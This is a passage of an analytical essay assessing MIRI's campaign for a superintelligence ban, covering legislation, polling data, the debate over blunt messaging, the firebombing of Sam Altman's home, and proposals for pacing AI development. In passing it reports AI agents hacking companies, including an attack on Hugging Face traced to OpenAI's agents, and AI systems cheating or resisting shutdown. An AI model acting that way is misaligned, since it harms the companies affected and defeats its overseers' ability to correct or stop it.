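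The incidents are a poorer explanation of why the sponsors chose a ban, because they also led other lawmakers to propose kill switches and ordinary oversight. Sanders had already quoted the call for a prohibition in March and compared the need for an AI treaty to nuclear arms control in April. Campaigners had therefore given him the idea and some of the language before the incidents created an opportunity to act. MIRI was one of these campaigners, but the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI were asking for much the same thing, so their efforts are other possible causes of any change that MIRI might claim credit for.

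The evidence therefore suggests that MIRI played a modest role in the American bill, mostly by helping to persuade Sanders that the danger was serious. ControlAI deserves far more credit than MIRI for the text of the British bill, which might well have been the same without MIRI's book. MIRI may have had a larger indirect effect by making the idea of a ban familiar to other campaigners and researchers, but the contacts and the wording of the bills don't show how large that effect was.

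MIRI was similarly restrained about its own influence when it responded to the debate. In "Meeting the moment", a post from autumn 2026, it announced that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It described this as following Coxon's resignation, the calls for a slowdown by company heads and employees, and the series of incidents with rogue AI.

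## Did the campaign change public opinion?

Polls don't show that MIRI's campaign changed what Americans think about superintelligence. In April 2026, about as many people worried that AI would end the human race as in June 2025, three months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. The campaign probably hadn't had a very large effect by April, but national polls are too imprecise to detect a small one. Americans' answers to several other questions about AI did become more negative in 2026, particularly on jobs. From July onwards, so much else happened that polls can't separate the book's influence from that of other events.

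### What would count as evidence

The simplest test is to ask the same question, in the same words, before and after September 2025, when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published. A change in the answers might have causes other than the book. Comparing people who came across MIRI's argument with people who didn't would be more informative. But someone who picks up a book with that title is probably worried already, so researchers would also need to question the same people beforehand.

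A survey experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers would give a chapter of the book to randomly chosen respondents and an unrelated text to the rest, then ask everyone the same questions, and preferably repeat them some weeks later. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would be due to the chapter. The experiment would measure how persuasive the chapter is, but not how many people the campaign reached.

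If 100,000 American adults read the book and all of them changed their minds, the shift would be too small for a poll of 1,100 people to detect. Those readers would make up about 0.04% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. The poll would have about a one in three chance of including even one of them, and its margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, a hundred times the size of the effect.

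A comparison of two polls is even less precise, because chance affects both. If their margins of error are 4 and 3.8 points, the margin for the difference is √(4² + 3.8²), or about 5.5 points. About 15 million adults would have to change their minds in the same direction to move opinion that far. Any effect large enough for polls to detect must therefore have come through television, podcasts, online videos and conversation.

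Even the media tour might not have persuaded enough people to show up in polls. MIRI claims "millions" of views for its interviews and appearances. If 5 million different American adults had watched one and a fifth of them had become newly worried, national concern would have risen by less than half a percentage point. Persuading a million people would be a remarkable achievement for a small nonprofit, but an ordinary poll would not detect the change.

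### The same questions before and after the book

Our World in Data, a website that tracks long-run trends, notes that data comparing opinion on AI over time is rare because most surveys capture a single moment. One exception is YouGov, a firm that polls its own online panel and has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

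YouGov asked the question in April 2023 and again that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reported the result from the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) gives two results from the months before the book came out, and YouGov (2026) gives one from six and a half months after.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
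| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | – |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 |

Concern rose by nine points between the end of 2024 and April 2026, which is more than chance would easily explain, but seven of those points came before the book was published. MIRI had announced the book in May 2025, mostly to people who already followed its work, so the announcement probably did not cause the increase by June.

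Measured concern rose only two points after publication. Given the margin of 5.5 points, the true change could have been between a fall of three or four points and a rise of seven or eight. The campaign could have raised concern by more than that only if something else was reducing it at the same time.

Concern was also slightly higher in April 2023, a few weeks after Yudkowsky's TIME article and the open letter asking for a pause. Without an earlier result, it's impossible to tell whether the article and letter raised concern. If they did, the effect had worn off by the end of 2024.

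Earlier questions in a survey can influence later answers, which weakens the comparison. In April 2023 YouGov asked about extinction in a poll of only three questions. In 2026 it asked at the end of a long questionnaire, after respondents had considered deepfakes, surveillance, weapons and other harms. Considering those harms first could have made respondents more worried, or made extinction seem remote by comparison.

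YouGov's other repeated questions show a similar pattern. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026. The share who were very concerned about misleading deepfakes was 63% in both June 2025 and April 2026. Opinion hardly changed in the nine months around the book's launch, though it had changed a good deal in the months before.

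The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52% were more concerned in June 2026, compared with 50% in 2025. The 2026 survey of 3,488 adults had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the difference could easily be chance. The big increase came earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023.

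Concern among adults under 30 rose from 47% to 55%, but it had also risen by eight points the year before. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the campaign, which relied heavily on podcasts and YouTube, raised concern among young adults. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell by five points.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys with Bentley University, reports that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. A successful campaign might produce such an increase, but the share had already been 40% in 2023. Among adults under 30, the share rose 11 points, after rising 9 points the previous year.

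These broader questions also don't measure what people fear, and much of the increase seems to concern work. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup found that the share expecting fewer jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% to 79%. Fear of extinction rose by two points in YouGov's surveys, compared with the 14-point rise in Quinnipiac's job figure. If the campaign had been the main reason people turned against AI, fear of extinction should have risen at least as much as fear of unemployment.

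Polls by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, are less useful for testing the book's effect because their questions changed. In October 2025, the pollsters asked about AI's environmental harm, and 72% of Americans were at least somewhat worried, according to AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025). A year later they asked about the pace of AI development, and 64% thought it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

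Other pollsters had asked similar questions earlier in the year. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents to a Fox News poll in January said AI was moving too quickly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Differences in samples and wording are a more likely explanation for the gaps between the three results than a drop in concern about the pace of AI over a summer in which AI agents hacked several companies.

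### How wording changes support for a ban

Many Americans opposed superintelligence well before the campaign. In September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, on whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63% said yes. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported that 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know.

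The Future of Life Institute paid for a poll of 2,000 adults that began on 29 September 2025, 13 days after the book came out. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), says 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The poll has no comparison from before the book. The closest earlier figure, 63% in 2023, is almost identical but came from a different question.

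The 64% combines two groups who want different laws. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, while 34% would allow it once it was proven safe. MIRI's position is closer to the second group's, since its ban is also conditional.

Respondents had also read that critics warn of "extreme risks", and had rated several reasons for and against superhuman AI, including human extinction. This helped them answer a question about something most had rarely considered, but the result describes people who had just spent several minutes thinking about AI. In the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. At least 37% must have supported both, so many respondents may have been expressing general caution rather than choosing a particular policy.

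The Future of Life Institute released the poll alongside its October statement calling for a ban. Poll sponsors choose which questions to ask and which answers to emphasise, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

The AI Policy Institute's later poll shows most clearly how much the alternatives matter. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its paper *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents the results as support for mandatory safety standards, not for a ban. The table lists the poll's questions alongside others from 2023 to 2026.

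| Date | Proposal | For | Against, or prefer the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% | 16% |
| June 2026 | Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% | 8% |
| June 2026 | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, instead of no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| June 2026 | The same temporary ban, instead of mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
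| September 2026 | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| September 2026 | A pause on more advanced models, instead of continued development | 48% | 31% |

Support for the temporary ban fell from 63% to 21% when the institute offered mandatory standards, rather than no regulation, as the alternative. The ban would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe, a condition much like MIRI's. So the 82% who said companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI can't all count as supporters of MIRI's policy, since most people who want AI to be safe choose ordinary regulation when it is an option.

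The question also favoured ordinary regulation by describing the standards as including safeguards to prevent AI from evading human control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to build such safeguards for a superintelligence. Respondents who assumed the standards would work had little reason to choose a ban, so the 21% doesn't measure how many would support one if they thought the standards would fail.

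The highest figure for a permanent ban, 68%, comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm that asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports majority support in both parties, including 63% of Republicans. But the question combined the permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI, so respondents could not support one and oppose the other.

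Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that 48% preferred a pause to continued development when Politico asked only about a pause that month. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, after the summer's hacking incidents and the warnings from AI company employees. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China.

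Wanting AI development to continue is consistent with opposing superintelligence. MIRI exempts narrow AI, but its ban would stop the general-purpose models that many people think of as "AI". The ban also needs China as a partner. The AI Policy Institute found that 55% of voters supported international coordination on AI and 26% opposed it, a much smaller majority than the 86% who wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

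### How much voters care about extinction

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction also vary with the question. Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two results are compatible, since a person can think a risk is moderate but not high.

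Some of this worry may not be specific to AI. When YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, 41% were concerned, only slightly fewer than the 45% who said the same of AI in April 2026. But some respondents may have had AI in mind in both cases.

MIRI hoped that voters would influence officials. For that to happen, voters have to care about extinction when they vote, not only agree that it is possible. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

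A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. About 2% thought extinction likely and did rank AI that high, so most of the voters who gave AI high priority did not expect it to kill everyone.

Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which is a little unfair. People who expect AI to kill everyone may put rent or healthcare first because they think the danger is far off, or because no candidate offers to address it. They may also say extinction is likely without believing it firmly enough to change how they vote. The poll came before the hacking incidents and before any member of Congress had proposed a ban, so the share of voters who put AI first may have grown by the November elections.

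Fear of extinction also remained less common than other fears about AI. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. In YouGov's April survey, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 45% about it replacing human jobs. Judging by these polls, a legislator would please more voters by regulating deepfakes or protecting workers than by banning superintelligence.

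### What else could have changed opinion

A confounder is anything else that could have caused the change credited to the campaign. The table lists the main confounders in the year after the book came out, along with some polls published soon after each one.

| Date | Event | Polls that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish the book | Future of Life Institute (October) |
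| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute releases the Statement on Superintelligence | Fox News (January), Quinnipiac (March), YouGov (April) |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model | Economist/YouGov (May), The Argument, AI Policy Institute and Pew (all June) |
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the attack later traced to OpenAI's agents | Data for Progress (September) |
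| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar announce their bill | Data for Progress (September) |
| 8–12 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown | Politico and CBS News (September) |
| 29 September 2026 | AI company heads sign the White House accord | AP-NORC and ABC News (October) |

The Statement on Superintelligence, which came out five weeks after the book and before the incidents, could also have influenced public opinion. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Prince Harry and Meghan Markle among its supporters. They may have brought the subject to many people who had never heard of MIRI. YouGov's April result therefore measures the combined effect of both campaigns and other events that winter.

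The polls from September and October 2026 are even harder to interpret, because by then Americans had heard about the hacking incidents and Coxon's warning. Hacking was the most common fear in the October poll, which fits the news better than it fits a book about extinction. To estimate the book's effect on these results, pollsters would need to have asked the same questions before September 2025 and again in June 2026, just before the incidents.

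Treating every later event as a rival explanation could also understate the campaign's effect. Yudkowsky and Soares had briefed Sanders, so if his bill made people more worried, some of that effect might be due to MIRI. People who had already heard MIRI's argument may also have found the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents more alarming. National polls can't measure either indirect effect.

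Counts of news stories or internet searches would be hard to interpret for similar reasons. A count could test the impression of MIRI's staff that journalists were mentioning rogue superintelligence more often, but stories about the book would have to be separated from stories about the October statement, the bills and the hacking incidents. Since Trump's order on terminology, a count of the term would also include government announcements unrelated to MIRI's warning.

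### What happens when people learn more?

MIRI expects people to worry more as they understand the danger better. Bryson Gillette's survey allows an indirect comparison, because it tested respondents on what current AI systems can do. Among those who scored highest, 79% considered human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest.

This fits MIRI's expectation, but it doesn't show that knowledge causes concern. The highest scorers were also more likely to have a university education and higher incomes. The test included questions about whether AI systems can deceive people and act to prevent their own shutdown, so people who had heard warnings about AI would tend to score better. The comparison may partly show that people who have heard the warnings are more likely to accept them, or that worried people pay more attention to such warnings.

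The results also depend on how researchers measure knowledge. In YouGov's survey at the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI worried that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. But in Bryson Gillette's survey, people who claimed advanced knowledge or worked in technology tended to have views similar to those of the lowest scorers. They supported regulation but were more willing to let technology companies influence the decisions.

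None of these surveys separates people who read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from people who didn't, so they can't show whether the book changed its readers' opinions. An experiment with the book's text would not need many more people than the existing polls. If about 1,600 people read a chapter and another 1,600 read something else, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in concern. They could also offer participants the same choice between a ban and mandatory standards, to test whether the chapter persuades people that ordinary regulation would fail, a premise of MIRI's policy, or only makes them more afraid of AI.

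## What is the dispute over absolute messages about?

An absolute message is a claim stated without hedging. MIRI's message is that building superintelligence would kill everyone and that governments must stop it outright. Polls can't show whether it persuades people, so those who share MIRI's worry have had to argue about it from experience and judgement. Some think it is the only honest way to speak, while others think it is overconfident or that it damages the case for regulating AI.

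### How the two camps describe themselves

Scott Alexander wrote in his review for Astral Codex Ten that he once asked MIRI why he should give it a grant when newer groups had Harvard graduates or a celebrity spokesman. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander counts himself among the incrementalists, who he says are mostly "uncertain and confused" and looking for the least bad option. They put the chance that AI turns against humanity at perhaps 5, 15 or 30%, and they also worry about delaying a useful technology for too long.

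Alexander says MIRI thinks this is like wearing a hard hat to survive an asteroid. He guesses that MIRI puts the chance of extinction at 95–99%, though he finds it cagey about the number. MIRI doesn't expect a warning clear enough to make waiting safe.

He noticed that both camps refuse to adjust their message for public relations, yet each believes its own message is better public relations. Incrementalists think moderation preserves their access to universities, industry and government. MIRI thinks the public is sick of hedged speech and might rise up against AI if someone put the case plainly. This is a reason to be suspicious of both camps, since it's comfortable to believe that saying what you think is also the best tactic.

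### Soares's case for blunt speech

Soares gave the fullest defence of MIRI's approach in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), about two and a half months before the book came out. He urged people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. He argued that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of an idea and treat the idea accordingly. He used "courage" to mean naming the real problem, not being rude. A speaker can tell a senator that AI may kill everyone and add that the senator doesn't have to agree.

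Soares's main anecdote is about a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied with worries "much bigger than that", including a superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

Soares also reported that MIRI approached about seven national-security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, Jack Shanahan gave his qualified statement, and one said they had no time. Elected officials were much less willing to comment publicly, as Bourgon also found.

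The official at the dinner already feared superintelligence before anyone at the table mentioned it, so the story shows that the guests misjudged their listener, not that blunt speech changed the official's mind. The endorsements are better evidence that officials will tolerate a blunt book, but none of the security endorsers mentioned a ban.

Soares's other example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction, but they weren't, and the governor vetoed the bill. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived, while Soares concluded that it failed because it was too mild. Ted Cruz and JD Vance had attacked AI regulation for helping China or protecting established companies, which suggested to him that politicians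 hadn't understood that the bill was about extinction. To him, asking for annual reports didn't fit with believing that everyone might die. He admitted that he and his friend had each found support for what they already thought.

Readers of Soares's *A case for courage* on LessWrong challenged him on this. One commenter, apparently Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, said that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and that he couldn't name anyone it would have won over. He also thought it was a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when talking to someone who doesn't find it obvious. He believed officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable.

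Soares replied that the dinner took place in late 2024, before the models that most startled Washington, and that he had met receptive congressional staff since the summer of 2023. He thought examples of AI systems cheating or resisting shutdown had mattered at least as much as new capabilities. He recalled telling the drafters of SB 1047 that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the debate, though he said this might be hindsight. The two may therefore have agreed about the bill's chances but disagreed about its purpose.

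### Four questions in one argument

People who argue about MIRI's message often treat four separate questions as one: whether the claim is true, whether anyone can be so certain of it, whether it persuades people, and whether it makes smaller measures less or more likely to be adopted. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, whether the claim is true doesn't determine whether it will persuade people or keep a useful law from passing.

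Several of Soares's readers separated the questions. One rejected the statement in the book's title but agreed that people should be honest about their beliefs. Another said that the position to state without shame could simply be that the danger is real and society should do more about it. Soares himself considered it courageous for AI developers to say that every company, including their own, should be shut down, if they believe it. A third commenter, who put the risk at around 25%, wouldn't call for a stop without knowing what kind of stop it would be. He compared such a call to that of the Iranian leftists who confidently said the Shah's regime should end and then got something they hadn't wanted.

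A writer who thinks the claim is false made a different complaint in July 2026 in Persuasion, an online magazine. The writer was answering an earlier article there by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, who had called for a treaty to ban superintelligence. The writer wanted government standards and independent testing, and thought talk of extinction could drown out "more sober public deliberation". The writer argued that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, that a program that improves programs is only the latest step in making computers easier to use, and that any such improvement eventually levels off. The writer also argued that a ban might block tools humanity needs to survive, because an AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine.

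Improvement may well level off, but that is little comfort if it happens far above human ability. The point about vaccines is better, although both MIRI and ControlAI would allow other AI development that might produce them. As for drowning out sober debate, smaller measures stayed on the agenda. Members of Congress proposed kill switches and ordinary oversight in the same months that Sanders and Casar proposed their ban, though this doesn't show that the call for a ban helped the smaller measures.

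| | Is the danger real? | Is near-certainty justified? | Does blunt speech persuade? | What happens to smaller measures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soares** | Yes, extinction is the most likely outcome | Considers the exact odds secondary | Yes, including with officials | Timid bills can do harm |
| **Alexander** | Yes, with a risk of about 25% | No | Unsure | Some demands to stop weaken the fallback plan |
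| **Shlegeris** | Yes | No | Depends on what listeners already believe | A blunter SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass |
| **The Persuasion writer** | Not as described | No | Gives no evidence | Fear may drown out debate about standards |

Alexander is uncertain about persuasion partly because he had misjudged Yudkowsky before. He once doubted that writing Harry Potter fan fiction was a good use of Yudkowsky's time, but then kept meeting students it had drawn into AI safety. He called the book another "crazy shot in the dark", but noted that most Americans with an opinion on AI already disliked AI, so the right book might find a receptive audience.

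### Losing credibility if the predictions fail

A warning that doesn't come true can make people ignore the next one. By November 2026, some forecasters thought AI might begin to improve itself very rapidly in 2027. In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz expected critics to call the forecasters discredited if that didn't happen. He thought they should lose some credibility, about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others thought Clinton was 99% certain to win.

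This defence works for people who give probabilities, but it weakens as those probabilities approach certainty. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of extinction within ten years and a sceptic gives 1%. If humanity survives the ten years, the evidence favours the sceptic by 0.99 to 0.5, or about two to one. If the first forecaster had said 95%, it would favour the sceptic by about twenty to one.

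Ten years without a superintelligence would not disprove the claim in the book's title, but they would count against Soares's ten-year estimate. Few members of the public will distinguish the two. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critic, apparently MacAskill himself, expected readers to remember the book as a "shut-it-all-down-now" manifesto, whatever qualifications it contained. But if a catastrophe happens, people who hedged by calling it a small risk will have failed to warn anyone effectively.

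### Polarisation

An uncompromising message can turn possible allies into opponents. In the discussion of *A case for courage*, one commenter urged people to call those who build advanced AI evil, and to shame and ostracise them until they left the industry. Another forum member, TsviBT, objected that he was closing off communication and polarising things. The commenter replied, "Yes, I am," and argued that a decade of polite persuasion had failed.

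Soares had instead asked people to describe the danger plainly, and he acknowledged in a footnote that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. But listeners may not notice the difference. If they believe a company is about to kill everyone, they can easily come to condemn its employees, some of whom are the researchers and potential whistleblowers campaigners need.

MIRI's defenders can reply that moderation didn't prevent hostility to SB 1047. MIRI has also found admirers across the political spectrum, and the authors' anniversary post lists Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon among those who praised the book. The proposed ban may still become a partisan cause, though more because of who took up the idea than because of how MIRI phrased it. Its chief sponsors in Congress are Sanders and Casar, on the left, and Trump opposes slowing down.

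### Free advertising, and harms that already exist

Gary Marcus's complaint that talk of doom attracts investors became more persuasive in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower development while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that reactions ranged from calling the essay a marketing ploy to saying it didn't go nearly far enough.

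A hedged message is probably better advertising for an AI company than an absolute one. The company gains if people believe its product is immensely powerful and the company is careful enough to control it, but gains much less if they believe nobody can control it and governments should shut the project down. Companies can still repeat MIRI's warning about how powerful the technology is while leaving out the rest, and MIRI can't stop them.

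According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected to the 2023 pause letter because it dwelt on hypothetical threats instead of the misuse of AI that was already happening. Alexander answers such arguments by saying that both dangers could be real, and that proving one doesn't disprove the other. That is a fair point, but campaigns about the two dangers still compete for attention.

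One reader of Soares's essay therefore suggested opening with jobs and deepfakes and coming to extinction later. Someone who had worked at PauseAI for about a year replied that the group had tried this. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody joined. Campaigns about copyright attracted little attention either. The commenter now wanted extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI did. This is one organiser's experience, and the artists may have wanted protection for their work rather than a pause, but it shows that present harms aren't an easy way to recruit people to a campaign about extinction.

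### Violence

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), he had written online about AI causing human extinction and had praised "the Warrior", who is willing to kill for his ideas. Officers found a manifesto advocating the killing of AI executives and investors, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty.

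PauseAI condemned the attack. It said the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. In December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. He joined more than a year before MIRI's book came out, so the book can't have started his interest in the subject, though it or the wider warnings may have added to his fear. Altman pointed instead to a magazine profile that questioned whether people could trust him. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him as saying, in reference to the profile, that "words have power too".

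There were other threats besides the attack. Ellis and colleagues report that San Francisco police responded to several against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, with various motives. One man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's staff over something he thought had been stolen. In the other direction, Marcus said that an investor had called for violence against him.

The partisan newsletter Dossier blamed the movement's arguments for the attack. Its article *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* names Yudkowsky and his book, and asks why anyone who really expects extinction would stop at writing articles. The writer concedes that the movement's prominent figures condemned the attack, but thinks this conflicts with their own reasoning, because a large enough harm seems to justify any response.

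Zvi Mowshowitz had rejected that reasoning days after the attack, writing in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that such violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that nothing damages a cause more. MIRI's own premises also count against such violence. If any group anywhere could build a fatal system, hurting one executive would leave everyone else free to continue, and it would make governments less willing to listen to the people asking for a treaty.

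MIRI is more exposed to the charge than other groups because it openly discusses force. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposals and the draft treaty both concern action by states, and neither authorizes private individuals to use force. But Alexander complained that the authors had made the passages on military strikes "unmissable", when they could have said in one sentence that they would follow standard arms-control practice. Bad-faith critics could then accuse them of wanting nuclear war. An unstable reader could sincerely make a similar mistake.

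Softer wording wouldn't remove the risk. The Dossier argues that even a modest probability of extinction leads to the same alarming conclusions, so Alexander's 25% estimate would be as dangerous as Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Silence would avoid the problem but would leave the public uninformed about what might be a real danger. Mowshowitz admitted that it would become harder to convey how bad the situation is without encouraging threats. PauseAI responds by giving frightened people something peaceful to do, because it thinks those without such outlets are more likely to act alone.

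### Pacing or a ban?

In autumn 2026 the argument shifted from messages to legislation. In a September essay, Amodei called for pacing, which he said "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. He thought even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and several other Anthropic founders had signed the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, and that the company had endorsed it.

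ControlAI's staff had rejected this approach before the essay appeared. In June, *Alex Amadori's Shortform* criticised an earlier policy essay by Amodei, arguing that restricting the release of powerful AI would not be enough and that governments had to restrict its development worldwide. Miotti took the same position on pacing in September.

Amodei gave more detail on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed:

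- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally;
- independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models;
- outside evaluators inside the companies;
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further;
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor.

He still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first and because he believed people could build AI safely. Sanders answered that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thought the waiting periods too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval",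 since nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers. Their objection is strong against testing models one by one but weaker against a fixed waiting period, which doesn't depend on a test.

By then, people who fear extinction disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander wrote that his first choice was a pause that every government agreed to, and his second was a pause among the more safety-minded companies. He objected to what he called SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that a worried company, employee or country should stop even if everyone else continues. If negotiations failed, he wanted the most careful companies to still be in the lead.

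Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this fallback was in practice the same plan held by people who openly want their own side to win the race. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that preparing for failure made sense, but rejected the excuse that someone else would build the dangerous system anyway. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggested a compromise in which a company pauses first, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow.

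Much depends on how well the fallback would work. Alexander thought a really good version had a chance of success above 90%. Suppose a careful company would succeed 90% of the time and a careless rival 50%. If the careful company stops alone and the rival takes its place, the chance of success falls by 40 percentage points. If their chances are 5% and 1%, it falls by only four points, and a dramatic refusal to continue looks much more attractive. People who disagree about how likely disaster is will therefore tend to disagree about tactics too.

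Both camps can cite the events of that autumn in their favor. Defenders of blunt speech can point out that MIRI and others demanded a ban when few politicians would discuss one, and that a year later a slowdown had become the moderate position. Incrementalists can answer that the company heads backed a mild request and would never have signed a demand to close their own laboratories. Amodei's stated reasons were early signs of self-improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face, neither of which was caused by either camp. Bold and moderate campaigners had also worked at the same time for years, so there is no period in which only one approach was tried.

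Both sides can also cite the setbacks as evidence. Trump rejected the slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. To MIRI's supporters, this suggests that leaders still don't understand the danger, while incrementalists think it suggests that a worldwide ban is unachievable when governments won't accept even a slowdown.

The camps differ on what pacing will lead to. Incrementalists hope that early rules will make stricter ones possible later, while ban advocates expect the companies to use weak rules as cover. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI proposed testing this in Anthropic's case by writing the strong bill that Amodei seemed to want and seeing whether the company backed it. Bullock liked Amodei's proposals but said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have done none of what they described.

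## What does research on persuasion and protest show?

Research on persuasion gives MIRI's message some support. Frightening messages usually make people more concerned, and warnings about extinction don't seem to reduce concern about the harm AI already does. But concerned people often don't act, and extinction came last when researchers asked Americans which AI risks would move them to act. Research on protest suggests that extreme tactics sometimes help a movement's moderates, but that extreme demands pursued by lawful means, like MIRI's, do little to help those moderates. Much of this evidence comes from campaigns about health, animals and the climate, so it applies to AI only in part.

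### Fear appeals and the need for a remedy

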